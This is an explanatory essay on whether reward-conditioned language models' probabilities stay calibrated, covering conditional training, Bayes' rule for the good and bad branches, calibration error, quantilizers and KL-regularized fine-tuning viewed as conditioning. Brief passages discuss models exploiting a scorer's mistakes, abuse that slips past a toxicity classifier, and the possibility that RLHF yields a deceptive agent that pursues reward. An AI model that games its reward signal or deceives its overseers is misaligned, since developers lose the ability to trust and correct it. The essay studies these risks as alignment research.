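# Whether a reward-conditioned language model's probabilities remain calibrated predictions

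## How reward-conditioned language models are trained and what calibration means for them

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and these probabilities add up to one. A reward-conditioned language model is trained on passages that are each preceded by a control token, a marker that records how well the passage scored on some test, such as a check for insults. A user who wants high-scoring text puts the high-score token first and lets the model continue.

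An ordinary language model's probabilities can naturally be read as forecasts. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.6, that word should come next in about 60% of similar places in text like its training data. This reading is less secure when the text begins with a high-score token. The 0.6 may then be a credence (a degree of belief that responds to evidence) about what high-scoring text looks like, or it may be only a tendency to write a certain way, which the developers wanted and the training produced. It is also unclear what happens to the forecasts when nobody supplies a token. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the training fits and which frequencies people mean when they call the result calibrated.

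### Next-token prediction and log loss

Language modelling breaks the probability of a whole text into a chain of next-token probabilities. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write out the standard form, which amounts to

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Training adjusts the network to lower the negative log-likelihood, or log loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01.

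The average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Suppose that in some corpus the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra 60% of the time, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 5%. (The figures are invented, but Keskar and colleagues use the same question to show how a well-trained model favours Canberra and still gives the other cities some probability.) A model that outputs exactly 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.82. A model that outputs 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has an average loss of 1.14, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. Training on log loss therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of what people write, including their mistakes. A real network trained on finite data only gets near the minimum, and how near has to be measured.

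### Conditional training, step by step

Putting scores into the training text is called conditional training. More recent work builds on the version that Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) presented in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They offered it as an alternative to the usual approach, in which developers first train a model on everything and then correct it, often by KL-regularized fine-tuning (reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model).

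Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments, using sentences for prose and lines for computer code. Each segment then gets a score, which can come from a classifier, a reward model or a human rater. They used a different program to score segments for each of their three tasks. For toxicity, they used a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. For privacy, they used a detector of personal information such as names and email addresses, and for code, a checker that counts violations of PEP8, the Python style guide. They flipped the signs so that a higher score is better.

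Segments that score at least a threshold, t, then get a good token in front of them, and all others get a bad token. This discards much of the information in the score. In the toxicity runs, the threshold was a toxicity probability of about 0.056%, so a sentence that the classifier rated 0.1% likely to be toxic got the same bad token as a string of slurs.

The model is then trained with ordinary next-token prediction on the whole marked sequence. The loss weights good and bad segments equally, so an insult after the bad token counts as much as a polite remark after the good token. In conditional training, the score is used only as context. Filtering, by contrast, drops low-scoring documents, and reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-likelihood by an exponential of its reward.

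The loss also covers the control tokens, so the model learns to predict, at the start of each segment, whether a good or a bad token comes next. It therefore estimates P(good) given the text so far, as well as what good and bad text contain.

To generate text, Korbak and colleagues put the good token at the start and sampled. The model had also learned to generate control tokens, which would otherwise appear in the middle of the output. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both the good and bad tokens to zero. As a result, only the first sentence directly follows a good token, whereas in training 99% of sentences had their own token (the researchers left a random 1% without one). For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write good tokens before new lines, and deleted them afterwards, which stays closer to the training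 format.

One network therefore produces several distributions over text. The good branch is its distribution after the good token, the bad branch is its distribution after the bad token, and the unmarked branch is its distribution when no control token is present.

The method is now used on much larger models than the 124-million-parameter ones of 2023. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used another language model to score whole documents, put one of five quality labels, from low to high, in front of each, and trained models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters on the result. During pretraining, the loss covered the label, as in Korbak's version. During supervised fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example conversations, the label was in the system message and the loss skipped it, so that stage didn't train the model to predict which label a text will have.

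### Where the idea came from

One precursor of reward-conditioned language models is CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce Research. Its control codes recorded where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum, or Amazon reviews. For reviews, the code could include the star rating, and the model wrote praise after "Rating: 5.0" and complaints after "Rating: 1.0". Keskar and colleagues wanted to control style and subject, but a star rating is a score, so CTRL was already reward-conditioned when it wrote reviews from these codes.

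The other ancestor is reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The usual approach is to predict reward and pick actions with high predicted reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input instead. The network receives a command of the form "get this much reward in this much time" and learns which actions were taken in past episodes that happened to earn that much. Schmidhuber explicitly describes the outputs as conditional probabilities. If two equally long paths lead around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, the network may learn to put 50% on going left, which is the frequency of that choice among past episodes with the desired outcome.

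Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that even a mediocre attempt is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result. Every attempt can therefore serve as training data if it is labelled with its return, the total reward of the episode. In their derivation, the distribution of behaviour given a particular return stays as it was in the data, and plain maximum likelihood fits it. The improvement comes entirely from choosing which return to request.

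Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used the architecture of language models for reward conditioning. They trained a transformer to predict actions from sequences that interleaved states, actions and the reward still to come. A model trained only on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths when they conditioned it on the highest return. On the Atari game Seaquest, they also set targets above the best episode in the data, and concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, report that users generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum. No episode in the data has such a return, so the model's probabilities have no observed frequency to be calibrated against. A good token doesn't have this problem, because some real text always carries it.

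*Quark* (2022) combined the two lines of work in a fine-tuning method that sorts rewards into a few levels, gives each level a token, and repeats the process on fresh samples from the model. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) applied the same binning to chat replies and conditioned on the top bin at test time. Korbak and colleagues moved the tokens into pretraining. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues replaced the single good-or-bad label with a vocabulary of 844 features of the upcoming text, which a user can switch on or off.

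### What the branches contain

If conditional training succeeds, Bayes' rule fixes the contents of the good branch:

P(x | good) = P(good | x) · P(x) / P(good)

Here P(x) is how often continuation x occurs in the corpus, P(good | x) is how often the scorer marks it good, and P(good) is the share of all continuations that the scorer marks good. All three depend on the preceding text, which the formula omits for brevity.

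In the capital of Australia example, we can assume the scorer marks the Canberra sentences good with probability 0.9, the Sydney sentences with probability 0.4 and the Melbourne sentences with probability 0.2. We use probabilities because the scorer judges whole segments, so a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may be marked good if it continues "or so most tourists believe".

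| Continuation | Share of corpus | Chance of a good mark | Product | Good branch | Bad branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.783 | 0.194 |
| Sydney | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.129 |

The products sum to P(good) = 0.69, and dividing each product by 0.69 gives the probabilities in the good branch. The same calculation gives the bad branch, using the chances of a bad mark (0.1, 0.6 and 0.8), with products that sum to 0.31.

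Sydney still gets a fifth of the probability after the good token because it made up a large share of the corpus and 40% of its examples pass the scorer. The scorer affects these probabilities only through the ratios between its pass rates. Halving every pass rate, to 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, would halve P(good) but leave these probabilities unchanged. A high probability after the good token therefore doesn't show that the scorer was strict.

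The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the condition from the text. Keskar and colleagues used it this way to compute which source a given sentence most resembles, from p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c), where c is a control code. With the figures above, 0.783 × 0.69 / 0.60 = 0.9, which is the scorer's pass rate for Canberra. A model that has learned both P(good) and the branches therefore contains an implicit copy of its scorer, including its errors.

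Putting the branches together again returns the corpus:

P(x) = P(good) · P(x | good) + P(bad) · P(x | bad)

For Canberra that is 0.69 × 0.783 + 0.31 × 0.194 = 0.60, and the other two cities get 0.35 and 0.05. Castillo and colleagues write the same identity for a model that must infer from context whether it is reading Wikipedia or Reddit, stressing that the weights change with the context. A few Reddit-like sentences can make an ordinary model write like Reddit. If the preceding text lowered P(good) to 0.30 without changing the branches, the mixture would give Canberra only 0.37. Once someone supplies the token, the weights no longer apply and the prediction comes from one branch.

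The identity holds for frequencies in the corpus, but a trained network satisfies it only as far as training has made it do so. Because almost every segment has a token, the network has had little direct training on the left-hand side.

### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases where it states a probability of 0.7, the event happens 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The common summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines by grouping predictions with similar confidence into bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

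ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc the share of them that are right, and conf their average stated probability.

Suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions. It gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on 60 of them, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. It gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.11.

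The model's accuracy, 71 correct answers out of 100, is separate from its calibration. If it gave the same answers but stated a probability of 0.71 for each, its ECE would fall to zero and its accuracy would not change. The probabilities would be less useful, though, because they would no longer differ between stronger and weaker answers. A model that is right 95% of the time but always states 0.80 has an ECE of 0.15. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) plots calibration error and classification error on separate axes, and some families of image classifiers do well on both.

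ECE in this form measures calibration only for the top answer. This is a weaker condition than calibration of the whole distribution, and the difference can be large for a language model because most of its vocabulary is never the top answer. Log loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, whether common or rare. A model can therefore have a low ECE on multiple-choice questions and still predict ordinary text poorly.

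A model's ECE also depends on the population of cases used to measure it. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes it as ECE(θ; π), where θ is the model and π is the distribution that supplies the cases. People often leave π unspecified, which does little harm for an ordinary classifier with an obvious test set. For a good branch, this can cause confusion because at least three standards could apply.

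### Three things the good branch might be calibrated to

The most direct standard is frequency among text that the scorer marked good. In the example, Canberra appears in 78.3% of the good-marked continuations, and the good branch gives it a probability of 0.783. Training with log loss pushes the model toward these frequencies, and the training data are enough to check the match. Comparing the good branch with the 60% frequency in the whole corpus would wrongly suggest overconfidence, because that figure also includes text that wasn't marked good.

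Developers usually want text that is good, and they use the scorer as a proxy for that judgement. Suppose a careful reader would pass 95% of the Canberra sentences and 10% of the Sydney and Melbourne ones. Canberra would then make up 0.934 of the text the reader passes, well above the branch's 0.783. More training would not fix this, because it would only bring the network's output closer to 0.783. The error comes from the scorer's pass rates, so only a better scorer can remove it.

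The last standard is truth. Canberra is the capital of Australia regardless of what share of sentences say so. Checking calibration to truth requires collecting many questions, taking all the answers that get a probability near 0.78 after the good token, and counting how many are correct. The fraction could be 78%, but conditional training pushes towards that result only to the extent that the scores, and the corpus behind them, track which answers are correct. Korbak and colleagues scored for toxicity, personal information and code style, so a polite false statement with no personal information gets the good token as easily as a true one. The scoring model of Cui and colleagues does rate factual density and accuracy, as one of five qualities, including writing style and efficiency, behind a single overall label.

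## The view that the good token yields a genuine forecast

The argument for calling the good branch a forecast starts with how conditional training works. At every step, the network assigns probabilities to existing text that a scorer has already judged, and the loss depends only on those probabilities. The network writes nothing during training, so the scorer never judges its output.

### How the loss divides between the branches

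Fix the preceding text, and let c be the control token and x the segment after it. Let p stand for the true frequencies in the corpus and q for the network's probabilities. The expected log loss is then

L = −Σ_c p(c) log q(c) − Σ_c p(c) Σ_x p(x | c) log q(x | c)

The first sum covers the prediction of the token itself. The second contains one term for the good branch and one for the bad branch, each weighted by how often its token occurs. Each term has two parts:

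−Σ_x p(x | c) log q(x | c) = H(c) + KL(c)

H(c) is the entropy of the true distribution after token c, the loss even a perfect forecaster would have. KL(c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_x p(x | c) log [p(x | c) / q(x | c)], which is the extra loss from wrong probabilities. Only KL(c) depends on the network.

KL(c) is never negative. For any positive t, −log t is at least 1 − t, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Putting t = q/p gives KL(c) ≥ Σ p · (1 − q/p) = 1 − Σ q, where the sums run over segments that occur after c. The network's probabilities for those segments add to at most one, so KL(c) is at least zero. KL(c) is zero only when q = p for every segment. Each term is therefore smallest when its branch equals the true distribution of text with that token.

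The loss has no term that rewards the network for producing good text, so better answers can raise it. In the capital of Australia example, the true good branch gives Canberra 0.783, and the lowest possible average loss after the good token is 0.58. A network that gave Canberra 0.98, Sydney 0.015 and Melbourne 0.005 would answer the question better, but its loss would be 0.94. After the bad token, a network that ignored the token and gave the ordinary corpus frequencies would answer more accurately, but its loss would rise from 0.85 to 1.20.

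*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same target for return-conditioned models that choose actions, assuming unlimited data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the version for continuous returns, with probability densities in place of probabilities.

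An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows that such a forecast can be far from good advice. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that one action always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, and that past players chose each equally often. A model conditioned on a return of 1 will always take the second action. This is a perfect forecast, because every episode that earned 1 contained that action, but a poor decision, because the action earns only 0.1 on average. This kind of luck can't arise when a fixed classifier scores the finished text, but it can when the rater is an inconsistent human. The good branch would then include some text that the rater happened to score generously.

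The weights p(c) matter when training stops short of the minimum. Suppose the two branches together have an excess loss of 0.01 per segment. If 69% of segments have the good token, KL(good) can be at most 0.0145, but if only 5% have it, KL(good) can be as high as 0.2. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions can differ on the probability of any event by at most √(KL/2), so the error is at most about 9 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second. The toxicity runs of 2023 used a strict threshold that gave the good token to only about the safest 5% of sentences. With such a threshold, a low overall loss is weaker evidence about the good branch, which is the one people mostly use, than about the bad branch.

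### Where preference comes in

If the loss doesn't favour good text, the preference for it comes mostly from the user who picks the token. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) explicitly separates training from this choice in reinforcement learning. Training produces a distribution over actions for every return, and at test time the user supplies a separate function that sets the return to request.

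Developers also have some influence before that. Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate on training loss but chose the threshold partly by how well the model's samples scored. That choice favoured good text by changing which segments counted as good, and the network then fitted the new definition in the usual way.

Korbak and colleagues' sampling settings depart further from the forecast. They generated text at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and sampled only from the top tokens that together held 90% of the probability. In the capital example, these settings would raise Canberra from 78% to 87% and remove Melbourne. The forecast consists of the probabilities before these changes, so the frequencies in generated text can misrepresent it.

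### Steiner's contrast with reinforcement learning

In *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, Charlie Steiner (2022) used this property to argue for conditioning over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model writes text, human raters or a model of their judgements score it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Steiner describes the result as something like an agent that chooses words to steer towards the texts it favours. A model conditioned on ratings instead learns the distribution of responses that people might give, including the many responses that earn the same rating.

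If people write two very different answers to a question and raters like both, a forecasting model will produce each about as often as people do. RLHF with a weak penalty for moving away from the original model tends to remove any variation that affects the score. Steiner thinks the extra variety makes conditioning much better when a user wants something specific but hard to describe and would like to look through several drafts.

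Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training made the vocabulary of the samples somewhat less varied than that of an ordinary model, but the variety didn't collapse. A correct forecast could also narrow the vocabulary somewhat, because good text is only part of the corpus. These experiments don't compare conditional training with RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

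Steiner concedes that although conditioning changes the kind of problem the model is solving less than RLHF does, it makes that problem much harder, and models tend to perform worse on harder problems. Conditioning also still exploits raters' mistakes to some extent, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. For systems that act in the world instead of writing text, Steiner is unsure whether variety is worth much. The harder learning problem matters most for calibration, because a network trained toward the right target can still end up far from it.

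### Requesting an attainable score

How much a model exploits its raters depends partly on the score the user requests. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an analysis of how to use predictive models safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) count this as an advantage of decision transformers, because the user can request an exact reward and keep it within the range the data show to be attainable. Requesting a score beyond the data loses this advantage. Hubinger and colleagues say that requesting an attainable reward effectively treats the model as a quantilizer.

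A quantilizer is a decision procedure that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might plausibly do, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) notes that q = 1 gives imitation, while q close to 0 gives the best action in the base distribution.

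A quantilizer limits unexpected harm because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If actions cause harm that the utility function misses, the expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of choosing from the top 10%, for which the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution.

Bayes' rule gives the good branch the same limit. In the earlier formula for that branch, P(good | x) can't exceed 1, so

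P(x | good) ≤ P(x) / P(good)

If the good token marks exactly the top 5% of text by score, the ideal good branch is a quantilizer with q = 0.05. Suppose 0.01% of a corpus is abuse with odd spellings that always get past the toxicity classifier. This abuse would make up 0.2% of the good branch, but 1% if the good token marked only the top 1% of text, and 10% if it marked only the top 0.1%. Steiner concedes this kind of exploitation, which grows as the request becomes more extreme.

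A fixed threshold gives a less steady limit than a fixed percentile. In the middle of a quarrel, perhaps one sentence in a thousand would get the good token, and the limit would then be a factor of 1,000 instead of 20. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* similarly distinguishes conditioning on a set reward, which looks more like satisficing (settling for a good enough result), from conditioning on a percentile of the rewards seen so far, which implements a quantilizer.

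It isn't clear how much safety this adds. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* agrees that a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural quantilizer, but argues that any gain in power over the original model brings a matching increase in danger. Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a reward the system could exploit. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on true performance in all three. But only the strictest quantilizer on one task did substantially better than plain imitation, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse.

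The argument also depends on calibration. The limit of 1/P(good) holds for the true conditional distribution, and it holds for a trained network only if the network's good branch is close to that distribution. If the network gave the misspelled abuse a probability of 2% instead of 0.2%, the abuse would be 200 times as common as in the corpus, which is ten times the limit. The quantilizer argument therefore can't show that the good branch is a sound forecast, because that is one of its premises.

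### When a fitted frequency becomes a credence

A table that lists how often each sentence follows each token would match the corpus perfectly, but few people would say that the table has credences. The word is more reasonable for the good branch because, beyond matching the corpus, its probabilities are about something definite, respond to evidence, and fit with the network's other probabilities. These criteria concern how the probabilities behave and don't require the network to be conscious.

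The forecast is about what comes next, given the preceding text, in a segment from this corpus that this scorer marked good at this threshold. This is easily confused with a forecast of what a good answer would be. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that collected a language model's data, including the scraping and filtering, to a camera. The model predicts the world only as it appears through that process. A user can condition it on observations, such as a camera image of a diamond, but can't directly condition it on the diamond being there. They apply this even to metadata such as a web address, which somebody could fake or mislabel. A good token is metadata of this kind, because it records the scorer's verdict, which may be wrong.

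Unlike the table, the network responds to evidence. Most long passages occur only once, so the network must generalize from other passages rather than copy a list of past continuations. Suppose the question about Australia's capital appears in an article on common geographical mistakes, where 30% of continuations name Canberra, 60% Sydney and 10% Melbourne. If the scorer's pass rates stay the same, the good branch should lower Canberra from 0.78 to 0.51 and raise Sydney from 0.20 to 0.45. A mere habit of writing "Canberra" after the good token would not produce this shift.

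The token is also an unusual kind of evidence, because it comes before the segment but depends on all of it. A good branch therefore has to use information about how a sentence ends to predict how it begins. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar backward inference. If we learn that someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it was probably already there yesterday.

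The network's P(good), good branch and bad branch are always coherent with one another, because any such set of probabilities combines into one joint distribution. A contradiction is possible when the network also gives the same probability in another way, as it does when there is no token. If the two branches and their weights imply 0.60 for Canberra while the unmarked branch gives 0.75, at least one of the network's probabilities must be wrong. A coherent network can still predict its scorer's verdicts badly. A researcher can check for this by calculating the pass rate that the branches imply for a new sentence and comparing it with the scorer's actual verdicts.

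### A forecast of an imperfect scorer

One objection is that the scorer is only a proxy for quality. A toxicity classifier can miss a veiled insult and flag a harmless sentence that quotes an insult. If the good token doesn't reliably mark good text, it may seem wrong to call the probabilities after it a forecast of such text.

The reply is that the forecast is about the scorer's verdicts, so it can be accurate even when those verdicts are wrong. Someone who predicts which films a critic will praise can be well calibrated even if the critic has terrible taste. Likewise, a careful reader's disagreement with the scorer doesn't make the 0.783 for Canberra wrong.

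This reply works only if nobody takes the 0.783 as the chance that the answer is good or true. A developer who wanted a forecast of quality can fairly complain only about the scorer.

The reply is also weaker for text unlike anything in the corpus. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model rewarded for images that people find beautiful. It might learn to aim at beauty itself, at the rater's taste, or at the work of someone who wants the rater's approval. Conditional training is similarly ambiguous. Log loss favours a network that predicts the scorer's mistakes if the corpus contains enough of them. But if the scorer and a better judge would agree on every text in the corpus, the loss can't determine which of them the good token stands for.

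### When the tokens arrive after pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that supervised training always keeps a model predictive. They expect few problems when the new data resembles the pretraining data, but they worry more when somebody selects the data by a criterion other than how well it represents the world, because then no clear "camera" corresponds to the data. Training on the model's own samples raises a related concern. They apply the warning to decision transformers too. If the training isn't continuous with pretraining, using a supervised loss is no particular reason to expect the model to keep its earlier safety properties.

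The proof about log loss still holds despite this warning, but it only identifies the best possible probabilities for segments like those in the training data. It doesn't establish how the network produces them, or what the network will do with unfamiliar text. Hubinger and colleagues list several things that a capable language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world and a deceptive agent. All of these could have the same loss on the training data and behave differently on other text.

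Conditional pretraining is the most favourable case for the forecasting view because it keeps the whole corpus, including the bad segments, and uses the tokens from the start of training. The scorer then works like one more stage in the process that collected the data, so the model is still predicting the output of a clearly defined process.

Adding tokens to an already trained model is more disruptive. Korbak and colleagues tried to reduce the disruption by starting each new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, near the average of the existing embeddings. Sample scores and the model's general ability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning.

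The effects of a late start also lasted beyond this drop. In the task about personal information, the model with control tokens throughout pretraining had a final score of 0.0013 for the amount of such information in its samples, where lower is better. The score was 0.0018 when conditional training covered only the second half of the data, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. All three runs used the same corpus, scorer and threshold, so the loss gave their good branches the same target. If all three had reached it, their samples would have scored about the same, so at least two must have fallen short.

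## The view that KL-regularized fine-tuning is also conditioning

Developers of chat models usually use KL-regularized fine-tuning instead of a good token. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the best possible result of this training is the original model's distribution, conditioned on evidence about quality. If a tuned network reached that optimum, its probabilities could be forecasts in much the same sense as those of a good branch, even though fine-tuning rewards the network for writing good text and so seems further from forecasting than conditional training does.

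### Deriving the tilted distribution

Let π0 be the original model, π the model in training and r(x) the reward for text x. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π0)

where E is the average over text that π writes, and KL(π, π0) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π0(x)]. Without the KL penalty, the best π would write only the texts with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse. They point out that even a perfect reward function would lead to it, because expected reward gives no credit for variety.

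With the penalty, the best π is the tilted distribution:

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logs and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log [π*(x) / π0(x)] + β log Z. If we put this into J, the π0 terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of this kind and adds that the identity is still useful when a network can't represent π*, because the distribution with the highest J among those it can represent is the one with the lowest KL(π, π*).

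Bayes' rule for the good branch has the same form, P(x) · P(good | x) / P(good). The two match when π0 equals the corpus distribution P(x), r(x) = log P(good | x) and β = 1, which makes Z equal to P(good). Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying the rewards and β by the same number, leaves π* unchanged. Any other reward gives a different distribution.

In the capital of Australia example, suppose that the answer ends with the city's name and that the pass rates of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 are the chances that a rater approves. The rewards are then −0.105 for Canberra, −0.916 for Sydney and −1.609 for Melbourne. With β = 1, the tilted distribution is 0.783, 0.203 and 0.014, the same as in the good branch. Its objective is −0.371, which is log 0.69. The original model's objective is −0.464. A model that always answered Canberra would have an objective of −0.616, worse than either, because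 its KL penalty of 0.511 outweighs its better reward.

### Other values of β and other rewards

The match is easy to lose. The table shows the tilted distribution for the same question under different settings.

| Reward | β | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| Log of pass rate | 2 | 0.700 | 0.272 | 0.028 |
| Log of pass rate | 1 | 0.783 | 0.203 | 0.014 |
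| Log of pass rate | 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.103 | 0.004 |
| Log of pass rate | 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 |
| Pass rate | 1 | 0.717 | 0.254 | 0.030 |
| Pass rate | 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

Dividing a log probability by 0.1 raises the probability to the tenth power. Bayes' rule would give the same result if ten raters had independently approved the answer. A credence of 0.9998 would be reasonable after ten such approvals, but there was only one.

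Developers can also count a verdict twice without changing β. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment methods as layers, with the posterior from one stage serving as the prior for the next. This works well if each stage brings new evidence. But if a developer starts from the good branch and fine-tunes it with the same scorer, log rewards and β = 1, the probability of Canberra rises to 0.893, the same as with β = 0.5.

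Using the pass rate itself as the reward is an easy mistake, because a rater who gives one point for approval and none for disapproval produces that reward on average. No value of β corrects this, because getting the ratio of Canberra to Sydney right would need β = 0.62, while Sydney to Melbourne would need β = 0.29.

The 0.717 is still a conditional probability of a sort, because Bayes' rule gives it for an imaginary scorer that always passes Canberra, passes Sydney 61% of the time, and passes Melbourne 50% of the time. Any reward with a maximum can be turned into such a scorer, so saying only that fine-tuning is conditioning tells us almost nothing. We can check calibration only if we know what the model is conditioned on and can observe how often it occurs.

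Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which makes this harder. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard loss, under which the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a person prefers one text to the other. Suppose people compare two cities by judging each separately, and we keep only the cases where one passes and the other fails. Canberra then beats Sydney with odds of 13.5 to 1, although its pass rate is only 2.25 times as high. The reward model learns the log odds of passing instead of the log probability, so even if every part of the training works perfectly, the tilted distribution with β = 1 gives Canberra 0.956 rather than 0.783.

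### Yes-or-no verdicts on finished text

A small β does less harm when the reward for a finished text is either 1 or 0, such as 1 for a proof that a computer accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. Tilting then multiplies the probability of every accepted text by the same factor, e^(1/β), before renormalizing. Accepted texts keep their probabilities relative to one another, and the probability of rejected texts approaches zero as β shrinks. Dymetman proves that the limit is the original model conditioned on acceptance.

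The earlier example of whole sentences about Australia's capital shows this, with a fixed scorer and the same pass rates for the three cities. If the finished sentence gets a reward of 1 or 0, the tilted distribution gives the cities probabilities of 0.699, 0.270 and 0.031 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.783, 0.203 and 0.014, which are the good branch's probabilities. The scorer always gives the same sentence the same verdict, so ten verdicts carry no more information than one.

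We can therefore learn little from the value of β unless we also know the reward and the original model. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of outputs to pass, β has to be 0.23 if the original model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. He suggests that developers state the pass rate they want and work out β from it.

Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. With β = 0, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers achieves the same maximal objective. A model that always gives the same correct proof scores as well as one that keeps the original model's full variety of correct proofs. The penalty singles out the conditional distribution from among these for any positive β, however small. Many developers leave the penalty out. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski,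 Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) follows recent practice in using β = 0 by default, and treats β = 0.1 as a strong penalty.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Everything so far concerns the optimum, but what a training run actually produces is an empirical question. Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution. The main alternative is that it produces an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively. Korbak also distinguishes the optimum from the trained network in the last chapter of his thesis. He accepts that the distribution that maximizes the objective is a posterior, but treats the claim that trained networks are best seen as conditional models as separate and stronger.

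Hubinger and colleagues find the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Fine-tuning starts from a network that they think is probably predictive, and the network may stay predictive if the result of training depends heavily on the starting point. But training could also repurpose machinery the network had used to predict goal-directed people. The network might at first predict a very helpful agent. Later, training could strip away everything except that agent's search for high reward, because the network no longer has to predict anything else.

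If training instead tends to find the simplest network that does the job, that network might not be a conditioned predictor. A prompt supplies the condition as input, but a tuned network has to store it in its weights, where a complicated condition might take more room than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. Conditional training only partly avoids this problem, because the network receives the good token as input but still has to learn what the token stands for. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into the fine-tuning, or using a KL penalty, so that the network has to remain capable of general prediction.

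Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition fine-tuning imposed. A reward for helpfulness could condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and either kind of text would earn high reward.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise making the reward a log probability. A developer could ask people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property and use the log of their estimate. If that isn't possible, a bounded reward at least limits how much the distribution can change. With rewards between 0 and 1, tilting can change the relative odds of two texts by at most a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so the bound is very loose when the penalty is weak.

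### Runs that stop early

The theorem describes the result of a successful optimization, which many runs don't reach. Some developers skip the explicit penalty and stop training when the network is a set KL distance from the original. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the theorem covers this early stopping, but they conclude that the two approaches probably differ little in practice. They cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that, at a given KL distance, an explicit penalty yields more reward from the reward model than early stopping does, but no more of the true reward that the model approximates.

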